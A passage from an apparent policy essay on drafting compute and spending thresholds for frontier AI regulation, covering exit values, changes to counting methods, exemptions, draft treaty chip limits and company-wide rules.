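A model's training compute never falls, so an exit value matters only when someone revises the estimate. If a second calculation lowers the estimate from 1.06 × 10²⁶ to 0.97 × 10²⁶, an exit value of 0.8 × 10²⁶ keeps the model covered, and the developer gains nothing by switching to the method that gave the lower figure. If a model was covered only because of an arithmetic error, correcting the error should still release it at once.

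The SEC's 2026 proposal, which it had not adopted by late October, would replace the exit values with a waiting period. A company would enter or leave the top category only after two consecutive years above or below $2 billion. Two years is far too long for entry to an AI threshold, because the largest training runs would grow about 20-fold in that time at the growth rate up to 2024. A waiting period could work well for leaving if the duties depend on a company's revenue or spending.

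### When the counting method changes

Some questions about how to count training compute remain unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and what happens to the total if a model keeps learning while people use it. They also imagine that a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Two states with the same threshold in their laws could answer these questions differently, so California and New York would benefit from adopting a common method.

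The regulator could keep its method fixed for a year at a time and announce any change six months ahead. Until it has ruled on a new kind of operation, that operation should count, so that developers have a reason to ask. Before a change takes effect, the regulator should publish the old and new figures for every registered model. Suppose it decides to exclude synthetic data and to include work that a run repeats after a failure:

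| Model | Old total (10²⁶) | New total (10²⁶) | Position under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 0.98 | Below the entry value |
| B | 0.97 | 1.02 | Above the entry value |
| C | 3.10 | 2.85 | Above the entry value |

Anyone can see from such a table that the developer of model A would benefit, and can ask whether it lobbied for the change.

The law must also specify how it treats existing models. With an exit value of 0.8 × 10²⁶, model A stays covered, which removes most of the reward for lobbying. This is unfair to model A's developer, because an identical model that a competitor trains a year later would be treated less harshly, but the unfairness ends when the developer retires model A. Model B would become covered, and its developer should get perhaps 90 days to comply. The developer can no longer test model B before release, but it can test it now.

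Kempkes's control account for budget forecasts would also work for compute estimates. If a developer's last three runs ended 20% above its own estimates on average, the Office would raise the developer's next estimate by 20%. An estimate of 0.7 × 10²⁶ would become 0.84 × 10²⁶, which is enough to require notification. A company that starts a new run every few months would soon be subject to the correction, whereas a budget correction may come after the responsible minister has left office.

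### No exceptions where the harm could be catastrophic

Some people would reject any exemption, however well drafted, because one mistake could cost more than all the compliance costs saved. The arithmetic supports this view. If an exemption saves a developer $2 million but might contribute to a $100 billion accident, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that accident by less than 1 in 50,000, and no test of a model can measure a difference that small.

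Some draft treaties would also limit the speed of chips. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban any group of chips faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre would ban any above 10²⁰. At Miotti's limit, a secret run would need at least 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and more than three years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁷. This would give inspectors time to find the run, which they would lose if it were exempt from the speed limit.

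The objection holds for duties that prevent irreversible harm, which is why point 4 of the specimen clause allows no exceptions to them. It is much weaker for the duties to publish a framework or undergo a yearly audit. Many models above 10²⁶ will soon be ordinary, and a delay in auditing one of them is unlikely to determine whether a catastrophe happens.

A law without exceptions can also fail by being ignored or postponed. In the 2010s, governments rarely used the escape clauses in their fiscal rules and exceeded their limits anyway. A company can't ignore a regulator as easily, but it can ask the legislature for relief. The EU's postponement gave extra time to every company with a high-risk system, including those that were ready. A narrow exemption for one model does less damage than a delay for the whole industry, though an exemption procedure won't stop companies from lobbying for a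 general delay as well.

### Case-by-case judgement or whole-company rules

Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models into two groups. A model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP is practically the same as one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶. Officials who judged each model individually could ignore harmless large models and examine dangerous small ones.

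The United States tried something close to this in 2026. In June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government would get early access to new models but no authority to block them. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use them, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that it approves releases. Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which models counted as frontier models and whether the review was really voluntary. The White House finalised its framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).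 ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

A few months of an unpublished, nominally voluntary scheme are not a fair test of case-by-case judgement. A law could make the criteria public and require written reasons. But officials would still have to decide whether each model deserved their attention, and the EU's evaluation unit is small. A threshold lets them make that decision with little effort and save their judgement for the models above it.

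Ball and Ramakrishnan make a stronger case for regulating whole companies. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations but could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and programming. They add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or run hundreds of small models together. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold.

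They are largely right about what the duties should cover. But $1 billion is also a bright-line threshold, with the same drafting problems. A company that spends $1.05 billion could move $100 million of research to a partner, and someone would have to decide which research is advanced enough to count. The threshold also misses efficient developers. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 price, renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, so a company could train such a model while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

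ARI's blueprint covers only developers that reach both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs. This spares small developers but lets a company escape by staying under either number. A law that applied at either 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in research spending would be harder to avoid. Its duties could then cover the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider. The specimen clause would then need to say that an exemption for a single model leaves the developer's company-wide duties in place, including protecting its training methods and monitoring models that only its own staff use.
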